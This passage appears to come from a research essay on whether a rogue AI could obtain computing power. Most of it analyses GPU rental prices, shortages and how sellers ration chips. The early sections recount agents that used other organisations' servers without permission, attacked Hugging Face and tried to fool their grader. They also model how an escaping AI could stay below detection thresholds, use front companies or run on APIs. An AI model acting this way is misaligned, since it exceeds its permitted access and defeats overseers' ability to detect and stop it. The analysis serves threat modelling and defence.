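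An agent that expected to be caught might want to move to rented servers, but it would have to copy its weights there. Anthropic and OpenAI require two people to approve access to model weights. Google DeepMind was planning a similar rule, and Wiblin knew of no such rule at Meta. An AI could therefore have money and a company willing to rent it servers, but no copy of itself to run on them.

### Whose compute the agents used in July 2026

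Two months later, OpenAI's agents used several organisations' machines without permission. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and had intended to keep the agents offline and apart from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents communicated through an improvised message board, and that about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

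The agents mainly wanted a high score on the test, not independence. Much of what they did was an attempt to fool the program they thought would grade them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that this didn't improve their scores. The incident is therefore better evidence about how agents behave when they run short of compute on a task than about how an AI would behave if it wanted to escape.

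The models depended on OpenAI's GPUs to run, although the agents also ran commands on a virtual machine that a customer had rented from Modal, a cloud company, and on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, by OpenAI's count. They used the Modal machine largely to reach the internet and as a base for the attack, and they searched Hugging Face's systems for information about the test. The attack faded when a large group of their runs stopped at once early on July 12, although Hugging Face did not lock the agents out until the next day. On July 25 OpenAI stopped all use and training of the model that had done most of the hacking, which shows that the owner of the chips can completely cut off an AI that has nowhere else to run.

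OpenAI gave each agent a budget that limited its reasoning. The longer an agent could work, the more likely it was to join the message board. As the agent that started the board ran out of budget, it passed its notes to a newer agent with the same task and a much larger budget, which went on to direct hundreds of others. Some agents mentioned how much budget they had left when they offered to help. Coordinators recruited agents that were nearly out of budget for experiments that might teach the group something but could ruin those agents' chances on the test.

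When compute ran short, the agents moved work to whichever of them had some left, without buying any. OpenAI describes this as pooling computing power across separate runs. Getting into other systems also used compute. In its first public account of the incident, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the models had used a substantial amount just to reach the open internet. An AI with very little compute might not have enough to steal more.

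### The cost of being noticed

Heavy use of OpenAI's systems drew attention to the agents. On July 4 they sent so much traffic through a shared internal service that it stopped working, and OpenAI opened a security investigation the next day. OpenAI removed some of the agents' access and wiped an earlier message board when it rebuilt the service.

However, this did not stop them for long. Staff had already seen warning signs in May and June, but the tests resumed on July 7, and OpenAI began shutting them down only after another alert on July 19. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents rarely thought about hiding from people, so a group that tried to hide might have lasted longer.

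If staying hidden is a limit, the formula min(*M*/*p*, *A*) needs another term:

useful compute = min(*M*/*p*, *A*, *D*)

Here *D* is the most compute the AI can use without somebody finding it and shutting it down before it has finished. Suppose it can pay for 58 GPUs and sellers will supply 200, but using more than 16 would give it away. It can then use only 16, and neither more money nor more supply would help. For compute that it takes from its developer, *M*/*p* and *A* don't apply, and it can use the smaller of *D* and what its permissions allow.

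*D* is separate from *A*, even though discovery usually ends with the owner of the chips cutting the AI off, because the two limits would lead a rogue AI to behave differently. If too few sellers will serve it, it should look for more of them, but if it is worried about exposure, it should turn down GPUs it could afford, because each new account and invoice is another record that could lead somebody to it. Wiblin notes that a rogue deployment inside an AI company would have to avoid raising suspicion in cloud logs, billing records and network monitoring, and that all of these would have to be consistent with each other if anyone investigated.

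In practice there may be no fixed number of GPUs at which an AI gets caught. The risk may simply rise with each one. Suppose each server leads to discovery at a rate of *h* per month, and whoever finds one server finds them all. A group of *n* servers will then last 1/(*hn*) months on average, so

expected compute before discovery = *n* × 1/(*hn*) = 1/*h* server-months

The number of servers cancels out. If *h* is 2% (an invented figure), the AI can expect 50 server-months in total, however many servers it rents at once. With $100,000 a month, it could rent seven H100 servers and expect to keep them for about seven months. With twice the money, it could rent fourteen, but expect to keep them for only half as long. Either way, it could expect to spend about $690,000 before somebody found it. With more money, it would get compute sooner, which would help if it had a deadline, but it would not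 get more compute in total.

If finding one server doesn't lead to the rest, however, each server would last 50 months on average, and fourteen would provide twice as much compute as seven. Qu and colleagues assume something like this when they treat each copy of their agent as disposable. But copies can't do much together without sharing accounts, money or messages, which makes them easier to trace to one another. Training a large model is especially hard to divide among copies that share nothing.

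The value of *h* also depends on whose machines the AI runs on. Rein's estimate of days to weeks was for a company that monitors its own agents. An ordinary cloud company has less reason to investigate a customer who pays on time, so a rogue AI might last much longer on rented servers, though it would have to pay for them, while its developer's closely watched compute is free. This weakens the claim that exposure is always the main limit, at least for an AI that rents only a few servers and causes no complaints.

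### Agents that need no GPUs of their own

Some agents could avoid the GPU market by paying to use another company's model, as Qu and colleagues' agent might. *Personality self-replicators*, a March 2026 post on the AI Alignment Forum, discusses agents like OpenClaw, which consist of a few text files and an open-source program that sends requests to a language model. Such an agent only has to copy the text files to copy itself, not the model's weights. The post compares these agents to computer viruses, both in the harm they might do and in how hard they might be to shut down.

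According to *Personality self-replicators*, early versions would probably use leading commercial models. The agent would reach these through an API, a connection that lets one company's software use another's. It would still pay for GPU time indirectly, but the model company would already have dealt with the shortages, contracts and credit checks. A GPU seller's customer vetting would not affect the agent.

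The usual reply is that very few companies sell models good enough to keep such an agent going, and those companies could cut it off. They are also more likely than a GPU seller to notice something wrong, because the agent sends them its requests. If this reply is right, access is still the limit, but it depends on the companies that sell models.

Model companies can also limit how much each customer uses. To analyse the July incident, Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 of free API credit from OpenAI in six days. OpenAI first limited them to 40 million tokens (pieces of words) a minute, then raised the limit to 400 million at their request. An anonymous customer couldn't expect the same treatment, although an agent that only had to keep itself running would need far fewer tokens.

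To cut off such an agent, a model company would have to distinguish it from legitimate agents that run on the same software. Its competitors would have to do the same, or the agent could switch to one of them. The reply also assumes that freely downloadable models will remain too weak for the job. They may not, since OpenAI wrote in August 2026 that open-source models would soon be about as capable as the ones in the July incident. Any company with GPUs could then host a suitable model and sell access to it, so many more sellers would have to refuse the agent. If they all refused, the agent could still run an open model itself, but it would have to find GPUs.

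## In a shortage, do sellers raise the price or turn buyers away?

A rogue AI that had to rent its own GPUs would find renting hardest in a shortage. Sellers with more customers than chips can raise the price until some customers drop out, or hold the price and turn some away. In the formula min(*M*/*p*, *A*), raising the price increases *p*, and a rogue AI with enough money can still get the compute it wants. Turning buyers away lowers *A*, and then more money helps only if another seller will accept it. The GPU rental market has had two shortages since 2023, and in each one sellers raised some prices and turned some buyers away.

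### Buyers with money and no chips in 2023

The 2023 shortage followed the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. According to *AI Startups Face Compute Shortage*, some cloud companies had ordered chips too late, Nvidia typically took months to fill an order, and Microsoft was rationing GPUs internally.

Cheah recalls in *$2 H100s* that the rental price of an H100 rose from about $4.70 an hour at first to more than $8. A buyer with $100,000 a month could have paid for 29 GPUs at $4.70 and 17 at $8.

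But many buyers couldn't get chips at any posted price. IT Brew's *Major cloud providers can't keep up with demand for AI hardware* (2023) quoted an engineer at a venture capital firm who said it was "literally not possible to get access" to the big clouds' servers without an existing contract or payment in advance. By August, Deccan Herald's *The desperate hunt for AI boom's most indispensable prize* reported wait lists of up to almost a year. George Sivulka, who ran a software start-up, used to just ask his cloud company for more servers, but now his contacts either didn't reply or put him on a four-month list. Eric Jonas, who was starting a drug discovery company, wanted 64 GPUs for six hours at a time and found "literally no capacity." Even at $8 an hour per GPU, each session would have cost only about $3,000, so the price probably didn't stop him. He was asking friends at equipment vendors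 and trading firms for spare GPUs.

Pascal (2023), in *Nvidia H100 GPUs*, collected accounts from founders and cloud executives, most of them anonymous. They said that Microsoft's and Google's clouds had effectively run out for anyone who wanted hundreds or thousands of H100s, and that Amazon's nearly had. Pascal guessed that unmet demand came to a few hundred thousand chips, worth $15 billion or more. Nvidia could have raised its prices until demand matched supply. Pascal wrote that it was doing so "to some extent", but that it ultimately allocated chips to the companies it preferred.

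These accounts probably make the shortage look more complete than it was, because reporters were looking for people who had failed to get GPUs. Inflection AI, a start-up that had just raised $1.3 billion, announced in June that it had acquired 22,000 H100s. The founders of SF Compute secured 512 after hundreds of emails and a dozen phone calls. Reports of how long buyers waited also vary. T0@st, in *NVIDIA AI GPU Customers Reportedly Selling Off Excess Hardware*, gives 36 to 52 weeks as the normal lead time for H100 servers at the peak, about as long as the worst wait lists at cloud companies. Cheah says the wait for H100s peaked at six months or more.

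SemiAnalysis's published price history is better evidence of rationing. For one-year H100 contracts, the middle half of the prices in its survey ran from $2.70 to $3.40 an hour in the first half of 2023, and from $2.65 to $3.30 in the second. So prices fell slightly during the months when founders reported the worst waits. If sellers had been using price to choose among buyers, prices should have risen. Cheah remembers the contract market differently, with sellers pushing for three to five years at $4 or more an hour and at least half the money upfront. Perhaps established buyers got the prices in the survey while desperate start-ups got the ones Cheah describes. That would also be a kind of rationing, since the price of the same chip would depend on who was buying it.

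Some GPUs sat idle while people queued for them. IT Brew also reported a complaint from the head of one GPU start-up that the large clouds rented servers out around the clock, so many went unused when the customer wasn't busy. An Nvidia executive quoted in VentureBeat's *Nvidia GPU shortage is top gossip of Silicon Valley* said that the company was "building plenty" and that much of the shortage at cloud companies was due to capacity they had sold in advance. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but if he was right, a buyer with money mainly needed a way to rent from another customer. In the summer of 2023, SF Compute was only just setting up to offer one.

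Cheah reports that several providers were charging about $2.85 an hour by the start of 2024, and TechPowerUp reported that the wait for an H100 had fallen to three or four months by mid-February. Small buyers noticed the improvement first. Tom's Hardware's *Buyers of Nvidia's highest-end H100 AI GPU are reportedly reselling them* attributed the improvement partly to Amazon letting customers book GPUs for short periods. Some companies that needed large clusters to train language models still faced delays of several months.

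### Sold out first, dearer later in 2026

The second shortage developed over the winter of 2025–26. SemiAnalysis' one-year H100 price rose from $1.70 in October to $2.35 in March, with nearly all of the increase coming after the new year. On-demand H100s sold out without first rising in price. SemiAnalysis' on-demand range stayed at $2.20 to $3.00 from October through January, and from February its table lists "Sold Out" instead of a price. AIMultiple's *GPU Index*, which tracks H100 prices at 33 providers, shows the same split, with the on-demand median roughly flat up to May 2026 while one-year prices climbed.

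Contract sellers can quote each new customer a higher price, while on-demand sellers seldom change their posted prices. SemiAnalysis says on-demand sellers raise prices only once their machines are full and they expect the machines to stay full at the higher price.

Customers then make the shortage worse by holding on to machines they might otherwise give back. A customer who gives up a $2.50-an-hour H100 for the weekend may not find another on Monday. According to SemiAnalysis, on-demand customers were refusing to give up their GPUs even after sellers raised prices.

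SemiAnalysis also reported that when it looked for 64 H100s or H200s (a slightly newer chip), half of the providers it asked had sold out. Most providers said they had no chips of that generation coming off contract. Buyers had already booked the new capacity due before August or September.

The argument that a rogue AI can always find one willing seller among many works only if sellers' refusals are independent. In a shortage they aren't, because the same surge in demand fills every provider's machines at once. If one provider turns a buyer away for lack of stock, the next probably will too.

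Even so, a buyer willing to pay more could rent B200s on Amazon's cloud at the $14-an-hour spot price, or rent part of a cluster from one of the companies that were subletting theirs. *The Beginning of Scarcity in AI* (Tunguz, 2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that rents for Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200, rose from $2.75 to $4.08 an hour in two months. CoreWeave raised its prices by 20% and its minimum contract from one year to three. The longer minimum acts as a further price rise, and it turns away customers who can't afford the larger commitment. At $2.35 per GPU-hour, one eight-GPU server costs about $165,000 for a year and $494,000 for three.

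On-demand prices caught up later in the year. Scott (2026), in *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%*, reported that Nebius raised its H100 rate by 53% between May and October. Ornn, a platform for trading compute, recorded a 22% rise in the month to 7 September, according to 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, a Korean news story. Ornn's price was volatile, ranging from the mid-$2s to above $3 within 30 days.

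| Date | H100 price per hour | Index and term |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $1.70 | SemiAnalysis, one-year contract |
| March 2026 | $2.35 | SemiAnalysis, one-year contract |
| April 2026 | $2.40 | SemiAnalysis, one-year contract |
| May 2026 | $2.95 | Nebius list price, on-demand, from Scott |
| Early August 2026 | $2.69 | Ornn, hourly rental, from 정 |
| 7 September 2026 | $3.28 | Ornn, hourly rental, from 정 |
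| 1 October 2026 | $4.50 | Nebius list price, on-demand, from Scott |
| Mid-October 2026 | $2.74 | Completed rentals at neoclouds, from EconoTimes |
| Mid-October 2026 | $3.53 | Median advertised on-demand rate, from EconoTimes |

None of the autumn figures is a one-year contract price, so the table's $1.70 and $4.50 are not directly comparable. Comparisons within one row's index are safer. At Nebius, $100,000 a month paid for 46 H100s in May and 30 in October. Rents began to fall in November, according to The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates*.

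### Why a seller might refuse a higher offer

SemiAnalysis argued in April that AI tools can return five to ten times what they cost, so rents could go much higher before customers cut back. If that is right, sellers charging $2.35 an hour could have charged much more. Two classic economics papers examine why a business might keep its price that low, though neither is about computers.

Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler, in *Fairness as a Constraint on Profit Seeking* (1986), surveyed Canadians about which business practices they considered fair. Of those asked about a hardware store that raised the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 the morning after a snowstorm, 82% called it unfair. In an example closer to the GPU market, a popular car is so scarce that customers have to wait two months, and a dealer who had been charging the list price starts to charge $200 more. This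 was unfair according to 71%. People generally accepted a price rise that covered higher costs but not one that only took advantage of a shortage. A seller that wants repeat customers may therefore keep its price down and let a queue form.

Something like this may explain why SemiAnalysis found H100 contracts renewing at exactly the rate customers had agreed to two or three years earlier. If sellers look after their regular customers, a newcomer would be more likely to be turned away than charged a high price, because the regulars would already have the chips.

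But GPU buyers are mostly companies that expect to haggle, not members of the public judging a shop. Nebius also raised the price of a four-year-old chip by 53% within five months. Concern about fairness might delay a price rise for a few months, but it evidently didn't prevent this one.

*Credit Rationing in Markets with Imperfect Information* (Joseph Stiglitz and Andrew Weiss, 1981) explains why a bank may turn down a borrower who offers to pay a higher interest rate. Higher rates drive away cautious borrowers and encourage the rest to take bigger risks. Past a certain point, the bank loses more from defaults than it gains in interest, so it does better to keep the rate down and refuse some applicants, including some who look no worse than those it accepts.

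The same reasoning can apply to a long GPU contract:

expected revenue per GPU-hour = *p* × *q*(*p*)

Here *q*(*p*) is the chance that a buyer willing to sign at price *p* will keep paying until the end. As an example with invented percentages, suppose that 95% of the buyers who would sign at $2.35 pay in full, but only 70% of those who would sign at $3.00 do. The seller can expect $2.23 from the cheaper contract and $2.10 from the more expensive one, so it should refuse the higher offer. An unknown company that offered well above the going rate for a thousand GPUs might look like a risky customer, and a rogue AI behind a front company would have trouble avoiding that impression.

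The analogy with lending is weak in one important way. A bank hands over money and waits to be repaid, whereas a cloud company can take payment in advance and switch the servers off if the customer stops paying. In a shortage it can also rent them to somebody else almost at once, perhaps for more. So a default costs the seller least when refusals are most common. Stiglitz and Weiss's model fits multi-year contracts best, because neoclouds use those contracts to borrow money for new clusters and their lenders care who has signed. The model doesn't explain why servers rented by the hour sell out, but sellers' habit of posting a price and rarely changing it explains that well enough.

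### What caused the 2026 shortage

SemiAnalysis mainly blames demand for AI services, especially coding agents, image and video generation, and open models. *AI Value Capture* gives the firm's own use as an example, with its spending on Claude reaching an annual rate of $10.95 million. The timing fits, since customers took most of the remaining spare capacity in January and February, as Anthropic's revenue was soaring. The amount of compute for rent was also growing, which suggests that a fall in supply was not the main cause. New clusters kept opening, and customers had booked them months ahead.

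Phillips (2026) reports in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that the price customers pay for tokens plunged in 2026 while GPU rents rose, which is awkward for this account. Businesses' spending on AI slowed sharply, and an economist at Ramp, which tracks business spending, said that the heaviest users were slowing down the most. However, Phillips also says that usage surged. A model needs GPU time for every token it produces, whatever the customer pays, so demand for GPUs can rise while token prices fall. Usage would have had to grow very fast, because newer chips produce far more tokens per hour, but cheap tokens also encourage people to use more of them.

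The same divergence would squeeze a rogue AI that lived by selling AI work, since its earnings would fall as its GPUs grew dearer.

Memory prices are another possible cause. In the first quarter of 2026, contract prices for two common types of memory were about four and five times what they had been a year earlier. SemiAnalysis reports that server makers then raised their prices by much more than their costs had risen, and that some cloud companies delayed or abandoned new clusters as a result. That held back supply. But an H100 already in a data centre doesn't need new memory, so higher memory prices could have raised H100 rents only indirectly, by pushing customers who wanted newer chips back to older ones. 정 describes this happening in September, when companies that couldn't get enough of Nvidia's Blackwell and Rubin chips turned to H100s instead. Memory prices probably made the shortage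 longer and worse, but the existing machines would not have filled up without the surge in demand.

The case for blaming the shortage on lenders is weaker. Rike and Buchanan (2026), in *The Perilous State of the AI Trade*, report that CoreWeave pays about 7% on nearly all of its debt, but that investors now want 15% to 16% on its ordinary bonds. An extra eight percentage points on $1 billion of borrowing adds $80 million a year in interest, enough to make some new clusters unprofitable. But they were writing in November, nine months after on-demand H100s sold out, and Nebius still sold $5.75 billion of convertible notes (debt that investors can exchange for shares) in August. Expensive credit can't have started the shortage, though it may reduce the number of GPUs for rent from 2027 on.

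### How much was price and how much was refusal

In 2023, sellers limited access to compute more by turning buyers away than by raising prices. Short-term rents rose by 70% or more, but buyers who could pay them still often found nothing to rent. Having enough money did help, because sellers gave priority to customers who paid in advance for years at a time. On the terms Cheah describes, Jonas would have had to commit about $6.7 million to rent his 64 GPUs for three years, with at least half upfront, when he wanted only a few sessions at $3,000 each. A rogue AI with $100,000 a month would have been in much the same position. One with tens of millions might have got the compute, provided the seller was satisfied about who it was.

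In early 2026, sellers both raised prices and turned buyers away. The one-year price rose enough between October and March that $100,000 a month would buy about 58 H100s instead of 81, a drop of 28%. From February, a buyer who relied on on-demand rental might get none. But buyers could get around more of these refusals than in 2023 by paying more for spot rentals or sublets, and there were now several marketplaces for spare GPUs instead of one project trying to get started. A buyer who wanted a handful of GPUs could usually get them by paying more, sometimes several times the posted price, while a buyer who wanted 64 together more often had to wait.

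By the autumn, sellers were relying much more on price. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared what customers pay for each megawatt of data-centre capacity. CoreWeave's contracts of three to six months brought in about $40 million a year per megawatt, while five-year contracts at several companies brought in between $9.7 million and $18.7 million. SemiAnalysis' figures imply that a megawatt runs about 480 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, so each chip earned roughly $9.50 an hour on a short contract and $2.30 to $4.45 on a long one. Some of the gap may be due to differences in hardware or in when customers signed. But the gap suggests that a buyer who wanted a cluster soon, and only for a few months, could get one by paying two to four times the long-contract rate.

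CoreWeave might still have refused to sell one to a stranger. Nebius' managers said in the autumn that they could already sell all of the company's 2027 capacity on the terms of its latest contracts, and a seller with that much demand can choose its customers. The richest buyers were short of compute as well. In April, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said that the company was passing up projects because it didn't have enough. A buyer that large can outbid everyone else for the existing chips and still have to wait for manufacturers to make the rest of what it needs.

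## When compute is plentiful, does any paying buyer get it?

The 2023 shortage was followed by a glut of H100s that lasted until late 2025. If sellers had been turning buyers away only because they had run out of chips, anyone with money should have been able to rent during the glut. Some paying customers should still have been refused if sellers had other reasons too.

### How the first shortage became a glut

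Cheah, who co-founded Featherless.AI, a company that runs open models for its customers, reported in October 2024 that H100 prices had fallen from about $2.85 an hour at the start of the year. By August, a buyer who wanted some for a few days or weeks could get them at auction for $1 to $2 an hour. A budget of $100,000 a month would have paid for 17 H100s at the 2023 peak of about $8 an hour, 48 at $2.85, and 68 to 137 at the auction prices, provided the buyer kept winning auctions. Patel and Nishball also reported in October 2024 that on-demand prices had dropped noticeably within a few weeks.

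Late deliveries were part of the cause. Many of the H100s companies ordered in 2023 arrived only in 2024, along with the first of Nvidia's newer chips.

By then some of the buyers no longer wanted them. Start-ups had signed three-to-five-year contracts to get to the front of the queue, and had little use for the remaining time after training their first models. Others had paid upfront and then changed their plans while they waited, so the hardware was, in Cheah's phrase, "obsolete on arrival". Both groups resold what they had reserved.

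They had changed their plans because of open models such as Meta's Llama 3, which anyone could download. A small company could get better results for less money by fine-tuning one of these models (training it a little further on the company's own data) than by building one from scratch. Training even a small model from scratch takes at least 16 nodes, while fine-tuning usually takes one. Cheah estimated that fewer than 50 teams in the world were still seeking 16 or more nodes to train new models, and that more than 50 clusters of that size existed.

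The biggest AI companies were also leaving the rental market. Meta, xAI and arguably OpenAI were building their own clusters because rented clusters of about 1,000 nodes had become too small for them. The owners of the rented clusters then offered them to everyone else.

Cheah does not say how much each cause contributed, and his counts of teams and clusters are his own estimates. But the fall in prices was large and lasting. In SemiAnalysis' index, a one-year H100 contract still cost only $1.70 an hour in October 2025. Techzine's *GPU prices are sky-high, but poised to collapse* gives a much steeper fall, of 88% between January 2024 and September 2025. An 88% fall from $2.85 would leave a price of 34 cents an hour, so the figure probably describes one kind of server that started at a much higher price.

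### Why idle chips make sellers less choosy

Owners pay most of the cost of a GPU before they earn anything from it. Cheah put the cost of setting up and maintaining an H100 at $50,000 or more, and calculated that the owner of a new one would lose money over five years at any rent below $1.65 an hour. Some owners accepted less anyway, because they had already spent the money. An eight-GPU server draws about 10 kilowatts, so at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for one H100 costs about 13 cents an hour. An owner is better off accepting any rent that covers this and a few other running costs than leaving the GPU unrented.

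Owners also had reason to care more about filling their machines than about the price. An owner who charges $2.85 an hour but rents out only half the hours averages $1.43, less than one who charges $1.80 and rents out every hour. Cheah says that owners with a small or medium cluster, typically eight to 64 nodes, would rather undercut the main providers than risk having no customers. A start-up that owed $4 an hour for the next three years had a similar incentive, since reselling at $2 would recover half the money.

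Turning away a suspicious-looking customer also costs the seller more in a glut. At $1.50 per GPU-hour, an eight-GPU node brings in about $8,000 a month after electricity. Suppose the seller thinks there is a 1% chance that a stranger will cost it $100,000 through fraud or legal trouble (both numbers are invented), an expected loss of $1,000. If the node would otherwise sit idle, the seller does better on average by accepting. In a shortage, a seller with the same doubts can avoid the risk and lose almost nothing, because someone else would rent the node almost at once at much the same price.

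There is little direct evidence that sellers relaxed their checks. Cheah writes about prices, not vetting. The best example is still the commenter in the 2024 thread who rented three H100 servers without any identity checks, at about the time auction prices were lowest. Some reasons for refusing a customer, such as sanctions, also don't depend on how many chips are idle.

Start-ups and investors that had reserved GPUs for their own use began reselling them, which added many new sellers. This should help a rogue AI, which needs only one seller to accept it, but much of the resold time went through a few sites, including Vast.ai, Runpod and SF Compute. Cheah's article counts seven resale markets with H100s under $2. If the site decides who can open an account, the number of GPU owners selling through it doesn't affect a rogue AI's chance of getting in. If each site had the 95% refusal rate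 used earlier for illustration, the chance that at least one of seven would accept a rogue AI is about 30%, compared with 99.4% for 100 independent sellers. Real marketplaces may refuse far fewer customers. Still, a defender who wanted to vet the buyers of resold compute would have had to persuade a handful of companies rather than hundreds.

The market research firm TrendForce, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that the largest cloud providers, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle, kept their rates largely unchanged in 2025 while smaller competitors pushed the average down. The smaller providers therefore had the strongest reason to accept customers they didn't know.

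### Large clusters stayed expensive

Prices fell much less for large clusters with fast links. Cheah expected their owners to keep charging at least $2.90 an hour, because customers who needed such a cluster had no alternative. Voltage Park, a GPU cloud, was already charging more for H100s with InfiniBand, a fast type of networking used for training, than for H100s with Ethernet, which were good enough for running models. Cheah also predicted that a GPU in a 512-node cluster would eventually cost more than one in a 16-node cluster.

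A buyer could still get a cluster up to some size by paying more, but few sellers had larger ones to rent. Patel and Nishball found that most of the clusters neoclouds were setting up had 2,048 GPUs or fewer, so a buyer who wanted the 8,500 or so H100s needed to finish a GPT-4-sized run in three months would have had very few sellers to choose from.

The clusters that the big labs had outgrown came close, with around 8,000 GPUs each. Renting one for three months at $2.90 per GPU-hour would have cost about $51 million. Its owner would have lost nearly $17 million in rent each month it stood empty, a strong reason to accept anyone who could pay in advance. But neither Cheah nor Patel and Nishball mention an unknown buyer renting a cluster like this, so it is hard to say whether money alone would have been enough.

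Some large clusters were rented out cheaply, but not to just any buyer. Patel and Nishball describe venture capital firms that set up clusters for companies they had invested in or had other ties to. These firms rented out 512 or 1,000 GPUs for short periods at well below the usual price, in exchange for shares.

### The price cuts of November 2026

The second shortage continued that autumn. In November, The Information's *AI Inference Startups Are Quietly Buying Their Own Chips* reported that companies that lease GPUs and resell the capacity were struggling to find enough to lease, and that some had started buying chips instead.

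Then, on 24 November, SemiAnalysis told its clients that it was starting to see "signs of a broader pricing cooldown". According to a newsletter post, *AI* (Parekh, 2026), it found that SpaceX, a rocket company that also rents out Nvidia chips on a huge scale, had cut the price of Blackwell chips in small clusters from $15–15.50 per chip per hour to $10–12. Anthropic and Google pay SpaceX about the same for far larger numbers of chips, so small customers were no longer paying extra. A buyer with $100,000 a month could now rent 11 to 13 of these chips instead of about nine.

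SpaceX was also looking for new tenants for about 50,000 H200s, because Anthropic did not intend to renew its lease on them. It was offering them at about $5 an hour, 23% below the market rate, for leases starting in early 2027. SemiAnalysis thought SpaceX had cut its prices early because most of its leases are short and many next-generation Nvidia chips will arrive in 2027.

Musk denies that his customers are losing interest. According to 凤凰网's *马斯克再谈SpaceX算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商”* (2026), a Chinese news report, he said Anthropic had told him it would very probably keep renting from SpaceX and wanted much more compute. Earlier in the month, Anthropic executives had told analysts that the arrangement would not continue past mid-2027. Anthropic provided nearly a third of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter, so Musk has an obvious reason to play down the risk of losing it.

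Ornn's indices, which track the prices of completed rentals, show that prices also fell outside SpaceX. The late-November prices and percentage falls below come from *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片* (SpaceX资讯, 2026), a Chinese news story on a stock forum. The peak prices are calculated from those figures.

| Chip | Autumn peak, per hour | Late November, per hour | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
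| H200 | about $7.80 (11 November) | $6.53 | 16% |
| B200 | about $9.95 (8 November) | $9.07 | 8.8% |
| B300 | about $14.30 (mid-October) | $10.87 | 24% |

### A glut or a dip?

This price drop was small compared with the 2024 glut, when some owners rented out H100s for less than they needed to recover their investment. Even after the drop, B200s rented for $9.07 an hour, 48% more than in late August. That was also more than twice the $4.08 reported for Blackwell chips in the spring, when the market was already very tight, though the two figures come from different sources.

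The news from early December is mixed. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reported on 3 December that start-ups were quietly trying to offload compute they had committed to. *Some AI Devs Are Realizing They Rented Way Too Much Compute* (McKay, 2026) adds that one of them was a well-known company earning tens of millions of dollars a month, and that prices for multi-year contracts had fallen considerably. But it also cites a TechCrunch report that the rental indices from SemiAnalysis, Silicon Data and Ornn were holding fairly steady. If the indices are right, some companies may simply have too much compute while others still want more. However, most of the data comes from neoclouds and would not show a change at the hyperscalers.

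Steady indices are weaker evidence than they seem. At the start of 2026, contract prices rose months before on-demand prices did, and they could also fall first. Multi-year prices also depend on expected chip supply. According to Parekh, JPMorgan estimated in June that shipments of new AI chips would rise from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027. A new US rule that stops Chinese companies from using advanced chips in South-East Asian data centres may free up more chips. Stan (2026) reports in *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* that thousands of B300s had already gone up for sale.

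Some causes of the 2024 glut were back. Companies were reselling reserved compute, and large deliveries were on the way. Demand may also be weakening. An economist at Ramp told Phillips that businesses can now get a lot of work done with a fairly cheap model, much as small companies in 2024 found they could fine-tune an open model instead of training their own.

But in 2024 rental demand for large training clusters had collapsed, and there is no sign of a similar collapse yet. Gavin Baker, an early Nvidia investor, said that companies looking for at least 1,024 GPUs still couldn't find enough, even when they offered more than November's prices, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says Large, High-Speed GPU Cluster Rents Rise* (2026). If 2027's chips arrive on schedule and those buyers stop bidding, the dip could become a glut.

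### How much money could buy

In 2024, money was almost enough for a buyer who wanted a few nodes. H100 nodes cost between $5,800 and $11,700 each per month at auction prices, and several sites were competing to rent them out.

In December 2026 a small buyer still had many options. *Cloud GPU Rental Live $/GB VRAM-hr & $/GPU-hr Index*, a page that tracks small rentals, listed 82 offers on 3 December, 24 of them at least 20% below their median price over the previous 90 days. The cheapest per gigabyte of memory was a single MI300X, AMD's rival to the H100, at 50 cents an hour, or $365 a month. One such chip could run a modest open model, but a rogue AI that needed eight to twelve H100 servers to run one copy of itself would have to spend much more.

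Large buyers needed more than money even when chips were plentiful. In 2024 they had to pay a premium and find one of the few owners with a big enough cluster. In December 2026, a buyer who wanted 1,000 of SpaceX's spare H200s would have had to wait until the new year, pay about $3.7 million a month, and persuade SpaceX to divide the cluster and rent part of it to a newcomer.

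## Who is served first: relationships, credit and long contracts

When compute is scarce, sellers often choose a customer they know over a stranger who offers the same money. This is the strongest evidence for the view that access would hold back a rogue AI, which would have no history with any seller. But a buyer can overcome some of the sellers' reasons for this preference with money.

### How Nvidia divided its chips

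During the 2023 shortage, Nvidia largely decided which cloud companies had H100s to rent out, and it considered more than money. That September its chief financial officer, Colette Kress, told a conference that Nvidia asked for a purchase order but also asked what the customer planned to do with the chips and whether the work suited them, according to a news report reposted by the blog Climateer Invest (2023).

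In February 2024 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, assured investors that the company was even-handed. Customers who suspected favouritism might order more chips than they needed or turn to Nvidia's rival AMD, according to Fortune (2024). A cloud company that expects to receive half of its order has a reason to double it, and Nvidia would then struggle to tell real demand from padding. Huang's assurance was mainly useful to existing customers, because a newcomer with cash had no allocation. Cloud companies made up 40% of Nvidia's data-centre business, and Huang said they knew their quantities and allocations ahead of time.

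Some small cloud companies did very well out of this system. Futuriom's *Startup Profile* (2023) named CoreWeave, Lambda and Crusoe among those that Nvidia favoured. Sacra's *CoreWeave Nvidia-aligned Cloud Partner* suggests that Nvidia favoured CoreWeave because Amazon, Google and Microsoft were developing AI chips to replace some of what they bought from Nvidia, and CoreWeave wasn't. CoreWeave was Nvidia's seventh-biggest customer in 2023, and Nvidia also invested in it. According to Sacra's *Nvidia backstop fuels CoreWeave expansion*, Nvidia signed a $6.3 billion commitment in September 2025 to pay, through April 2032, for capacity that CoreWeave can't sell.

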